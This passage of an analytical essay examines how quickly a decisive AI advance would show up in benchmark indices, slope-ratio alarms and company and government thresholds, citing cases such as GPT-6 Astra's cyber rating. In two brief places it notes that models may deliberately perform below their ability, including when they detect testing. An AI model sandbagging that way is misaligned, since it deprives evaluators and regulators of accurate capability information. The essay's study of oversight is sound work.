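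AI systems may shorten the third kind of delay, because they can search old papers and test neglected ideas much more patiently than people can. Some evidence comes from the public contest where Muon first set records, in which entrants train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. METR (2026) sorted these records by the source of their ideas. Ideas taken directly from existing papers or software made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas made it a further 3.0 times as fast, and new ideas only a further 1.6 times. One late record revived a method from 2017. However, most of the early gains came from catching up with techniques that leading developers already used, so they do not show that the whole field had missed anything.

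Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two AI agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps. The better one reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline. The company's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested 18 models on a similar task, across 153 attempts without internet access. None invented a fundamentally new method, and the techniques behind the best results all resembled published ones. The best model reached the target in 2,726 steps, still behind a human record of 2,600.

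The strongest models retried failed ideas whenever they changed another part of the training, and some of those ideas then worked. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one failed run, or mistook their own programming errors for flaws in the idea. Human researchers can neglect a good method in the same way, so AI systems will reduce this problem only if they experiment carefully. Prime Intellect doubts that methods from such a small contest would necessarily help in real models.

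Agents can also find papers that people miss. *Agon* (2026), which describes an automated research system, reports that the system's first literature search took less than two hours and found a closely related robotics paper that a manual review had missed. This is a single case reported by the system's own developers, and METR warned in July that reports of AI contributions to research are biased towards successes.

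Automated searches can still make the small laboratory's mistake. In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) had AI agents combine known building blocks into new designs and compare them in models with only millions of adjustable numbers. The team then trained the best designs with up to 3 billion, and at 1 billion they outperformed the design of Meta's Llama 3.2. This is a sensible way to save compute, but the new method in the invented example would have failed the first round if the agents had tested it at 10¹⁵ FLOP. A search that compared how quickly each design improved across several sizes would have been much more likely to keep it.

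## How soon capability measurements would show a jump

Once a company has trained a strong model with a new technique, outsiders can look for its effect in the model's test scores. How soon they would find it depends on what the technique does. If a single release were worth two years of ordinary progress, anyone who tested it would notice within days. If the technique instead made successive models improve twice as fast as before, the first few would look like ordinary models that happened to score well.

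### One scale for models and benchmarks

No single benchmark can show a trend over many years. Early models score close to zero on a hard one, and a few years later every new model scores close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch AI uses the same approach for the ECI. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

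score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, is how sharply scores rise as models improve, and it is steep if all the questions are about equally hard. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

The table applies the formula to two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 4. The capabilities of GPT-4 and GPT-5 are estimates by Ho and colleagues. The third model is imaginary and is 0.55 units above GPT-5, which is how much Ho and colleagues found the best models improve in a year.

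| Model | Capability | Score on easier benchmark (difficulty 2) | Score on harder benchmark (difficulty 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 17% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 20% |
| Imaginary successor | 3.20 | 99% | 69% |

The successor is a full year ahead of GPT-5 but scores only six percentage points higher on the easier benchmark, compared with 49 points higher on the harder one. Researchers can use GPT-5's scores on both to measure how much harder the second benchmark is. A long chain of such overlaps lets them compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

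Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so a computer starts with guesses and adjusts them together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left release dates out of the calculation, so they did not assume the steady rise they found. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the ECI and GPT-5 scores 150, which makes one of Ho and colleagues' units equal to about 24 ECI points.

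The main simplification is to treat each model as having only one capability. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee calculated separate scores by subject. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Astra still had the highest overall score at the time. A technique that greatly improved one kind of work could raise the overall index only slightly.

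### Detecting a doubled rate of progress

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. The simulated models improved steadily until the start of 2027 and then improved twice as fast. The researchers tested each model on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks and added random noise. They then estimated the models' capabilities from the scores, fitted a line with one bend to the best models, and divided the slope after the bend by the slope before it. If this *slope ratio* passed a threshold, normally two, they counted it as an alarm.

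With moderate noise and all models speeding up, the method detected the acceleration two to three months after it began. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the moderate level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average, so a twofold acceleration could go undetected for more than half a year. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The method detected a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a twofold one.

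False alarms are the larger problem. When Ho and colleagues ran the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it gave an alarm 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period.

How far to trust an alarm also depends on how often real accelerations happen. Suppose that one period in ten contains a real doubling, and that the method catches 90% of them. Both figures are assumptions. Of 1,000 periods, 100 then contain a doubling, and 90 of those produce an alarm. The other 900 produce 342 false alarms. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is correct is:

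90 / (90 + 342) ≈ 21%

The chance that an alarm is correct rises to 42% with the lowest false alarm rate and falls to 16% with the highest. An alarm therefore roughly doubles the chance that progress has sped up, but it is still probably false. The absence of an alarm would be more informative, because under the same assumptions it would reduce the chance of a real doubling in the pace of progress from 10% to less than 2%.

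A second measure would help if its errors were independent of the first's. METR's *time horizon* is the obvious candidate. It is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. But Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explain about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The two measures cover many of the same models and concentrate on similar kinds of work, so an alarm from both is weaker evidence than two independent alarms would be. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

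### How small the early signal is

A doubling in the rate of progress would be hard to see at first on the ECI. The best score normally rises by 14 points a year, or 3.5 points in three months. At double that rate, it would rise by 7 points in three months, only 3.5 more than usual. That difference is barely larger than the uncertainty in one model's score. For example, Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5 with a 90% range of 159.3 to 165.8, or about three points either way.

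There would also be few models to average over. Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 reasoning models set a new record, or one every seven or eight weeks, so about two would appear in three months. Epoch AI has calculated a range that should contain the next record model's score 90% of the time if the trend continues. For mid-November 2026, the upper limit of that range was six points above the trend. If the rate of progress doubled, it would take about five months for a typical record model to exceed that limit.

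A decisive advance would be much easier to detect if it arrived all at once. A single release containing two years of ordinary progress would add about 28 points, several times the error in any one score. Epoch AI can also measure new models quickly. It published a score for Claude Fable 5.2 within two days of the model's release on 9 November 2026. The statistical difficulty is mostly in detecting changes in the rate of progress, such as the gradual acceleration people expect if AI systems take over more of the research.

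### The acceleration of 2024

When Ho and colleagues ran the method on their actual data, it dated the largest acceleration to April 2024. The best models improved by 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 afterwards. That is a 1.95-fold increase, just short of the researchers' twofold threshold, and any fixed threshold will miss some accelerations close to it.

Others have estimated the size and date of this acceleration, with different results.

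| Estimate | Measure | Start of faster progress | Change | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | Time horizon | 2024 | Doubling every 7 months, then every 4 | 1.75 |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmarks | April 2024 | 0.352 to 0.689 units a year | 1.95 |
| Ho and colleagues, with data from before 2023 | Combined benchmarks | Mid-2024 | Not stated | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI newsletter | ECI | April 2024 | 8 to 15 points a year | 1.9 |
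| Epoch AI newsletter | Time horizon | October 2024 | 40% faster | 1.4 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | ECI | September 2024, by definition | 6 to 14 points a year | 2.3 |

The last estimate compares models with and without reasoning, while the others test for a bend in a single series. Epoch AI warns in its newsletter that ECI scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. All six estimates show that progress sped up, but even in hindsight the ratio ranges from 1.4 to 2.3.

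April 2024 is also a strange date, because OpenAI released the first reasoning models that September. This may be because the fitted line can bend but not jump. Such a line has to start rising early to meet a sudden step, so a step in September could produce a bend in April. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted later results. For three of the four measures of capability, two separate lines did best, with reasoning models starting higher and then improving two to three times as fast. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's good results in June may also have contributed to the early date.

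METR first suggested in March 2025 that its time horizon might be growing faster. This was about eleven months after the fitted bend and six months after the first reasoning models. Ho and colleagues published their estimate in November 2025, 19 months after the bend. Epoch AI published its comparison of the eight curves on 16 April 2026, two years after the bend.

Most of this delay arose because nobody had the tools, so it does not show that detection is slow. METR introduced its time horizon in the same paper that contained the hint, and Ho and colleagues' method did not exist until late 2025. Epoch AI's later data indicate roughly what someone with the ECI could have seen at the time. On the older trend, a record model released on 12 September 2024 should have scored between 127.3 and 137.7. The first reasoning models fell inside that range, with o1-mini at 136.6 and o1-preview at 135.8.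 The full o1 model, released on 17 December, scored 142.7, above the upper limit of about 139 for that date. An observer with the index could therefore have had good evidence in three months, much as the simulation suggests. This estimate is slightly generous, because the range depends partly on models and test results that came later.

The main rival companies had released their own reasoning models by the end of March 2025, when METR's hint was only days old. Developers could see that a method worked on hard problems and did not need to know whether it had changed the slope of a trend. Trend measurements matter more to people who cannot see the method, or who want to know how important it is.

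Users can underestimate a large improvement if it reaches them in small steps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.0 units, compared with 0.6 from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though they say their estimates for the early models are unreliable. Yet many people were less impressed by GPT-5. Ho and colleagues suggest this is because OpenAI released several notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

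### Claude Mythos Preview

Companies can run the same calculation on models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic keeps its own version of the capabilities index and reported slope ratios between 1.86 and 4.3 in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, depending on how it divided the recent period from the earlier one. The lowest ratio is below Ho and colleagues' alarm threshold, and the highest is more than double it. The recent slope depended so heavily on one new model that small choices in the calculation changed the ratio substantially.

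Anthropic mainly wanted to know whether AI systems were speeding up its research, and it concluded that they had not caused the rise. Its checks of staff claims and its productivity estimates supported this conclusion. The researchers behind the gains it could trace also said in interviews that the models available at the time had not helped significantly.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but outsiders cannot check them. The cause of an advance matters less for recognising it than it did to Anthropic. An advance made by human researchers could still be decisive, and a company that looked only for AI-driven acceleration could correctly attribute the advance to them and then pay too little attention to its size.

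The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was less capable than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had shown to only a few partners. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, and the acceleration seemed to have ended because the model was back on the company's older trend. It was also unremarkable in Epoch AI's data, where it scored 155.9, four points below the score expected of a record model that day. Although this score is good evidence about what Anthropic was selling in April, it is weak evidence about the best model the company could build.

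Mythos Preview does not appear in the data Epoch AI used for its September 2026 analysis. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June, scored 162.5, compared with the 162.0 that the trend predicted. Someone who followed only the public index would have seen no acceleration that spring.

### The models of autumn 2026

By the autumn there were signs of another acceleration. Astra, released on 3 September, scored 166 in Lee's analysis, when the trend predicted about 165. On 8 October, Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that the index's upward trend "continues unabated". A month later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted there that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, higher than the trend before Astra would have predicted. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score.

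The trend gives about 168 for that week, with a 90% range from 164.5 to 174.1, so Fable 5.2 was almost exactly at the upper limit. A single result this high would happen by chance about one time in twenty. The matching score from a second company makes luck in one training run a less likely explanation. However, both models were scored on many of the same tests, so an error in the index could have raised both scores.

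The slope ratio depends heavily on the starting point. The table shows the rise to Fable 5.2 from each of four earlier record models, compared with the usual 14 points a year.

| Starting model | Released | ECI | Rise to 174, in points a year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 22.7 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 22.4 | 1.6 |
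| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 27.5 | 2.0 |

These ratios probably exaggerate the change, because they end at an unusually good model. Old scores also change when Epoch AI adds new results. Astra's score had risen from 166 to 169 by November, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 161.1 to 162 within weeks. If the starting models' scores also rose by a point or two, the ratios would be slightly lower.

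Progress appears to have been faster since the summer, but the evidence isn't yet strong enough to show that the rate has doubled. The next few record models should make this clearer. If the rate did double in June, a record model released in early February 2027 should score about 181, compared with 171 or 172 on the old trend. A gap of almost ten points would be hard to explain as noise.

### When the tests are too easy

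All of this assumes that the benchmarks are hard enough. Once the best models get nearly everything on a benchmark right, it is *saturated* and gives little information about how much better a new model is. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks were still well beyond the best models, though they suspected they had overestimated the difficulty. Less than a year later, the AI newsletter Latent Space reported that Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles.

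On the easier of the two invented benchmarks above, a model one year ahead of GPT-5 would score 99.2%, and a model two years ahead would score 99.9%. If the official key had a wrong answer for one question in a hundred, nobody could tell the two models apart by their scores on this test. Such errors are common enough that Epoch AI began publishing reviews of benchmark quality in October 2026. A very large advance could therefore look like an ordinary one until somebody wrote harder questions, and an unusual slope ratio would not appear before then.

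METR's time horizon has the same weakness, because few of its tasks would take a person more than a day or two. In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 14.5 hours, but the 95% range ran from 6 to 98 hours. The model was succeeding at nearly all of METR's tasks, so a model with twice the horizon might have had a range that overlapped almost completely with this one.

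Longer tasks are expensive to write and to test on people. When a task takes an expert a month, several experts each have to spend about a month on it before METR knows how long it usually takes. Models have been improving faster than anyone can collect this data.

### Abilities that nobody tests

The measures on which progress sped up in 2024 mostly cover mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and companies have concentrated their reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that progress on other work may not have accelerated as much.

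The one measure in Epoch AI's study that showed no acceleration was based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI thinks the result may be because companies have not trained their models for such restricted conditions. It also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real acceleration.

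Ho and colleagues looked for the opposite problem, that companies might be raising their scores on well-known benchmarks without making models better in general. They compared two groups of benchmarks, those whose results AI companies advertise and those whose results they don't. Models seemed 0.12 units more capable on the advertised benchmarks, equal to about two and a half months of progress, but a difference that size could easily be chance. This is mildly reassuring about the index up to 2025, though it doesn't show that either group of benchmarks resembles ordinary work.

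Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested this more directly by giving six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. A new technique could greatly improve such work without changing the index much.

A model may also perform below its true ability because of how the testers set up the test or because the model holds back.

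### Models and techniques outside the index

Public measurements usually begin when a company releases a model. On 4 December, Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, pointed to an Anthropic post that mentions an internal model with a score of 186.3 on the company's own index. Fable 5.2, the best publicly available model, had 179.4. Lifland compares the gap to the one between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and a reply calls it on-trend. Anthropic's scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's, so researchers cannot simply add the seven-point difference to the public record. The scores do show that the public frontier was behind the private one, but outsiders know the size of this gap only because Anthropic chose to publish it.

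The delay is longer for a technique that no company has yet used in a strong model. The index measures finished models, so a paper that describes a much better training method has no effect on it at all. Even after a company adopts the method, its effect may be too small to identify. Ho and colleagues estimated how capability rises with training compute when the method stays the same:

gain in capability = 0.168 × ln(increase in effective compute)

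A method that halves the compute needed for a given result has the same effect as doubling the compute. Muon, which did roughly this in Moonshot's tests, would add 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12 units. That is less than 3 ECI points, which is within the error range for a single model. A method that made training ten times as efficient would add about 9 points, or eight months of progress. The new method in the invented example of the two error curves, which was 113 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP, would add about 19 points.

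These figures are rough, because the multiplier came from only three families of Meta's Llama models and ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. They also assume the company changes nothing else. In practice it would probably combine the method with more compute, better data and smaller improvements, and the index would show only their combined effect.

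## What delay means for warning signs and rules that trigger action

A *governance trigger* is a stated condition that requires a company or government to act once it is met, whereas an unusual score on Epoch AI's index requires no action. Most triggers depend on how much computing went into a model, what the model can do, or how fast models are improving. Each type would miss some kinds of decisive advance and takes time to work.

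### Warning signs chosen in advance

People can also decide early what to watch for. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to do this. Researchers ask experts what current methods cannot do and turn each limitation into a milestone. The experts then map the milestones, drawing an arrow from one to another wherever progress on the first would allow progress on the second. A milestone is a canary, or early warning sign, if many arrows lead out of it or if it is a bottleneck on the way to something important.

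Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on AI that matches an average adult at the mental abilities needed for economically useful work. They took the milestones from interviews with 25 experts but drew the arrows themselves, so the map shows only their own hypotheses. They used it to suggest three canaries: the ability to represent the separate features of something so that a system can recombine them, flexible memory, and the ability to reason about things that are not visible, such as intentions.

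They thought the first of these might underpin mathematical reasoning. AI systems have since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so either models acquired such representations without anyone raising an alarm, or mathematics does not require them. It is hard to tell which, because there is no agreed test for the ability.

The method would probably not flag an ignored technique directly, since experts are unlikely to put something they consider a dead end on their map. But the canaries are abilities, whichever technique produces them. If a small group's unfashionable system began to learn continually from experience, which the map links to flexible memory, people using the map would have a reason to take it seriously despite poor benchmark scores, provided the group showed its results to somebody.

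Experts could adapt the mapping step by recording what prevents each neglected technique from working. For convolutional networks, they would have listed slow computers and a shortage of labelled photographs. The release of ImageNet in 2009 would then have been a signal to try them again, three years before AlexNet.

Cremer and Whittlestone assume that some time will pass between a canary, or early warning sign, and the advance it warns of, though they accept that progress could sometimes be very rapid. They also warn that a good map of what to watch for could show researchers what to work on, and so speed up the advance.

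The public also cannot see some of the best signs. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a 2025 post, lists what people should expect to see if general AI is only a few years away, including superhuman scores on very hard mathematics, widespread use of AI agents, and at least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models. Astra's near-perfect score on FrontierMath in 2026 fits the list. But according to the post, the most important question is how much AI is speeding up AI research, and probably no one outside the leading companies could tell. METR's work at Anthropic supports this, because the reviewers needed internal data.

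### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold applies to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and requires its developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later training that adapts the model, and places its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10²⁶ FLOP.

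The main advantage of these rules is that they can apply early. Before a training run starts, the developer knows roughly how much computing it will need, but nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. However, a compute threshold cannot distinguish a decisive advance from an ordinary large model. Training GPT-4 in 2022 took about twice as much computing as the EU's threshold.

Rules that apply only above a threshold of training compute would not cover a system that needed little of it. Byrnes guesses that about 2 × 10²² FLOP would be enough to train a system as capable as a person, which is 1/500 of the EU's threshold and 1/5,000 of California's. Greenblatt suggests that early versions would be a thousand times less efficient than the brain, which implies about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above both thresholds. Their estimates differ by a factor of 15,000, and there is little evidence for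 choosing between them. Lowering the thresholds enough to cover Byrnes's system would also bring in tens of thousands of groups, nearly all of them doing ordinary research.

Better methods also weaken a fixed compute threshold over time. In the invented example of two error curves, a model trained with the new method on 10²⁵ FLOP matched one trained with the old method on 1.1 × 10²⁷. A company could therefore use a tenth of the compute in California's threshold to train a model that would previously have required more than ten times the threshold. The European Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users, but only if it knows about the model.

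### Capability thresholds and GPT-6 Astra

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, regardless of how its developer trained it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's finding that nine of twelve published company policies contain such thresholds, and shows that the thresholds differ a great deal. OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking has no equivalent at Google DeepMind, and Anthropic dropped its cyber threshold in February 2026. Two months later, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview without a formal cyber threshold requiring it to.

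A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws unaided, or by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI still used its April 2025 wording when it assessed Astra.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers during training, so OpenAI built a test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. On this test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6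 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and used two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI released Astra two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside company Irregular reports its tests on real software and hardware. Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for Sol, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" class.

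The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a more demanding test on 1 December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended, but AISI still concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating.

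| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since OpenAI's first finding |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August | OpenAI cannot rule out the Critical level | 0 |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces this and pauses some internal work | 1 |
| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra meets the threshold | 26 |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | 28 |
| 10 to 13 November | AISI tests a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra | 96 to 99 |
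| 1 December | AISI publishes results for both models | 117 |

The company acted within a day of its own finding, but AISI's confirmation came 89 days after the release. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI needed only four days to test the newer model, but building the network had taken five months. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

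Astra is a fairly good case for capability thresholds, because the test was relevant, OpenAI ran it early and the rating changed what the company did. But OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to release the model. And the models that broke into Hugging Face in July had no Critical rating, so a model can cause real damage before it reaches the threshold.

Evaluators can also test an early, weaker version of a model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. It was published on 11 June, 65 days after Anthropic's announcement. Until then, some people had reasonably thought the model was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, because some of the published scores came from an early version that was close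 to GPT-5.5 and several benchmarks were too easy to separate the two. Similarly, AISI first reported that Mythos Preview had completed an earlier, weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts, then received a newer version that did better.

Thresholds in biology are even harder to apply. Anthropic measured how much its models improved experts' written plans for dangerous work, and set a twofold improvement as its warning level. Anterola and colleagues report factors of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small and had no error ranges, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little. A model may also perform below its ability if it detects that it is being tested.

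### Rate-of-progress thresholds

Rate-of-progress thresholds come closest to the definition of a decisive advance, because they compare new models with ordinary progress. The companies mainly use them to detect AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's threshold applies when a model causes a "generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. Its example is a step as large as the one from o1 to o3 in four weeks. Anthropic's April 2026 policy refers to "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities" and requires that automated research could plausibly explain much of the increase. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework refers to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" but gives no number.

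Anterola and colleagues looked for a rule that all three companies had in effect already accepted. They propose a threshold for any model that causes progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. This is closer to Anthropic's rule than it looks, because both amount to 12 extra months of progress. Three months at five times the usual pace produce 15 months of progress instead of three, and a year at double the usual pace produces 24 instead of 12.

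To apply the rule, they take the capability scores of two of a company's leading models, released at least three months apart. They divide the gain by the time between the releases and compare the result with an earlier, fixed rate. For Mythos Preview they used Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index:

Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview: (161 − 145) / 134 days × 365 = 43.6 points a year

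Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet: (138 − 122) / 357 days × 365 = 16.4 points a year

The ratio is 2.66, so Mythos Preview did not meet the threshold of five. It would have needed a score of about 175 instead of 161. Claude Opus 4.6 came out only 61 days before Mythos Preview, too recently to count under the rule, but using it would have given a ratio of 3.29, still below the threshold.

Anthropic's threshold is lower, and a ratio of 2.66 would exceed it. But Anthropic attributed the gain to its human researchers, so the second half of its rule did not apply. Anterola and colleagues suggest that a sharp acceleration may justify more safety measures whatever its cause, because it leaves less time to prepare for every other risk. This seems right for a decisive advance, which could come from people, AI systems or both.

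The rule is backward-looking. Mythos Preview could not have helped produce its own score, because Anthropic had to build it first, so any extra speed it gives researchers will appear only in later models. Anterola and colleagues accept this delay because they want a minimum standard that every company could agree to, but it means the acceleration may be well under way before the rule applies.

The rule could also miss a decisive advance entirely. Suppose one model contains two years of ordinary progress. If the company releases it three months after its previous best model, progress has been eight times as fast as usual and the rule applies. If the company waits six months, progress has been only four times as fast and the rule does not apply. A company could therefore avoid triggering the rule by delaying a release, which is why Anterola and colleagues suggest outside audits. They would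 prefer to count from the date a model became available internally, but companies do not always publish that date.

A threshold of five times the trend also depends on the baseline used. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Five times the trend would mean doubling every 1.6 months on the first estimate and every 0.9 months on the second. If the baseline kept moving, steady acceleration might never meet the threshold, which is why Anterola and colleagues fix the baseline to an earlier period.

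### The US government's response in 2026

The US government intervened in 2026 without a published threshold of any of these kinds. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the events. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

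The forced withdrawal came 66 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and three days after it released Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Governments can evidently act quickly when they already have the legal power, but outsiders could not tell what had triggered this decision. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework, so companies could not easily predict what would lead to another withdrawal.

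### Adding up the delays

Before a government can act on an advance made inside a company, officials have to learn about it, someone has to check it, and the officials have to decide what to do. The table adds up the time these steps take, using fast and slow examples.

| Step | Fast example | Days | Slow example | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: from knowledge inside the company to announcement | Mythos Preview | 42 | OpenAI's reasoning models | At least 295 |
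| Checking: from announcement or release to outside results | Epoch AI's study of Mythos Preview | 65 | AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra | 89 |
| Decision: from the prompting event to action | US withdrawal of Anthropic's models | 3 | California's SB 53, from introduction to taking effect | 359 |
| Total | | 110 | | At least 743 |

These examples come from different cases, and the steps can overlap. The Commerce Department may not have waited for Epoch AI or anyone else to check Anthropic's claims. Still, the fast total is close to the 108 days that actually passed between 24 February, when Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally, and the day the government forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's most advanced models.

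Byrnes estimates that superintelligence would arrive at most two years after the first impressive results. The fast response would leave about 20 months of those two years, which is enough to do a great deal, while the slow response would use all of them. If superintelligence arrived after three months, even the fast response would be about three weeks late. Byrnes's lower estimate is zero, which would leave no time for any response that depends on recognising the advance.

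Dangerous abilities also spread to open-weight models, which creates a separate deadline for responding. In 2025 tests, AISI found that the best open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in hacking, and later results showed a smaller gap. A fast response would take 68 days from the announcement, leaving roughly four to eight months before anyone could download a similar model. A slow response would take almost 15 months from the announcement, so the ability would probably be freely available before the new law took effect.

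### Ways to respond sooner

Disclosing internal use would make the most difference when the window is short. In the fast example, 42 of the 110 days passed before Anthropic announced the model. If it had told the government when internal use began, the remaining 68 days would have fitted within a three-month window, with about three weeks to spare.

Existing rules only partly achieve this. The largest developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but normally only every three months. Under the federal framework's 30-day period, officials would have gained access to Mythos Preview 12 days after Anthropic's staff did. The framework would not cover a model that a company never intends to release.

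Evaluators could check faster if they prepared difficult tests in advance. AISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra in four days because it had already spent five months building the network. Both models solved the network the first time AISI tested them, so AISI presumably needs to start building a harder one now. Preparing tests of research judgement in the same way would be difficult, since a single realistic test could last months.

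Staff with whistleblower protection could reveal an advance that their company had decided to keep secret. SB 53 protects employees who report certain catastrophic dangers, but its strongest protections are for those whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety risks. A researcher who notices that a new training method works surprisingly well may not be in that group, and such a method is not obviously a danger to report. Broader protection would help, but it would also lead to some mistaken reports. For example, Anthropic's staff overestimated several of Mythos Preview's research contributions even though they had full access to the model.

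None of these measures would help with a method that insiders had also overlooked. To find one, somebody would have to test neglected methods at several sizes and look for an advantage that grows with scale. According to the discussion of Byrnes's post, 3 × 10²³ FLOP cost about $200,000 in 2025, so the computing for a test at 10²¹ FLOP would cost under $1,000. Even at ten times that price, the computing for a thousand methods would cost less than $10 million. Writing the code and finding good settings for each method would probably cost more, although AI agents can do a growing share of this work. The strongest objection is that such a programme might find a decisive advance sooner than anyone otherwise would, and companies could then use it before anyone was ready. A government could keep the results confidential, but then only its own staff would know about the advance.

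People decide faster when they have agreed beforehand what to do, which is Grace's point about fire alarms. OpenAI could pause some work on Astra within a day partly because it had published its framework in December 2023 and had already decided that a Critical model would need stronger safeguards. A government could also state in advance which findings would lead to an inspection, which findings would lead to limits on access, and who decides.

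### False alarms and the case against early triggers

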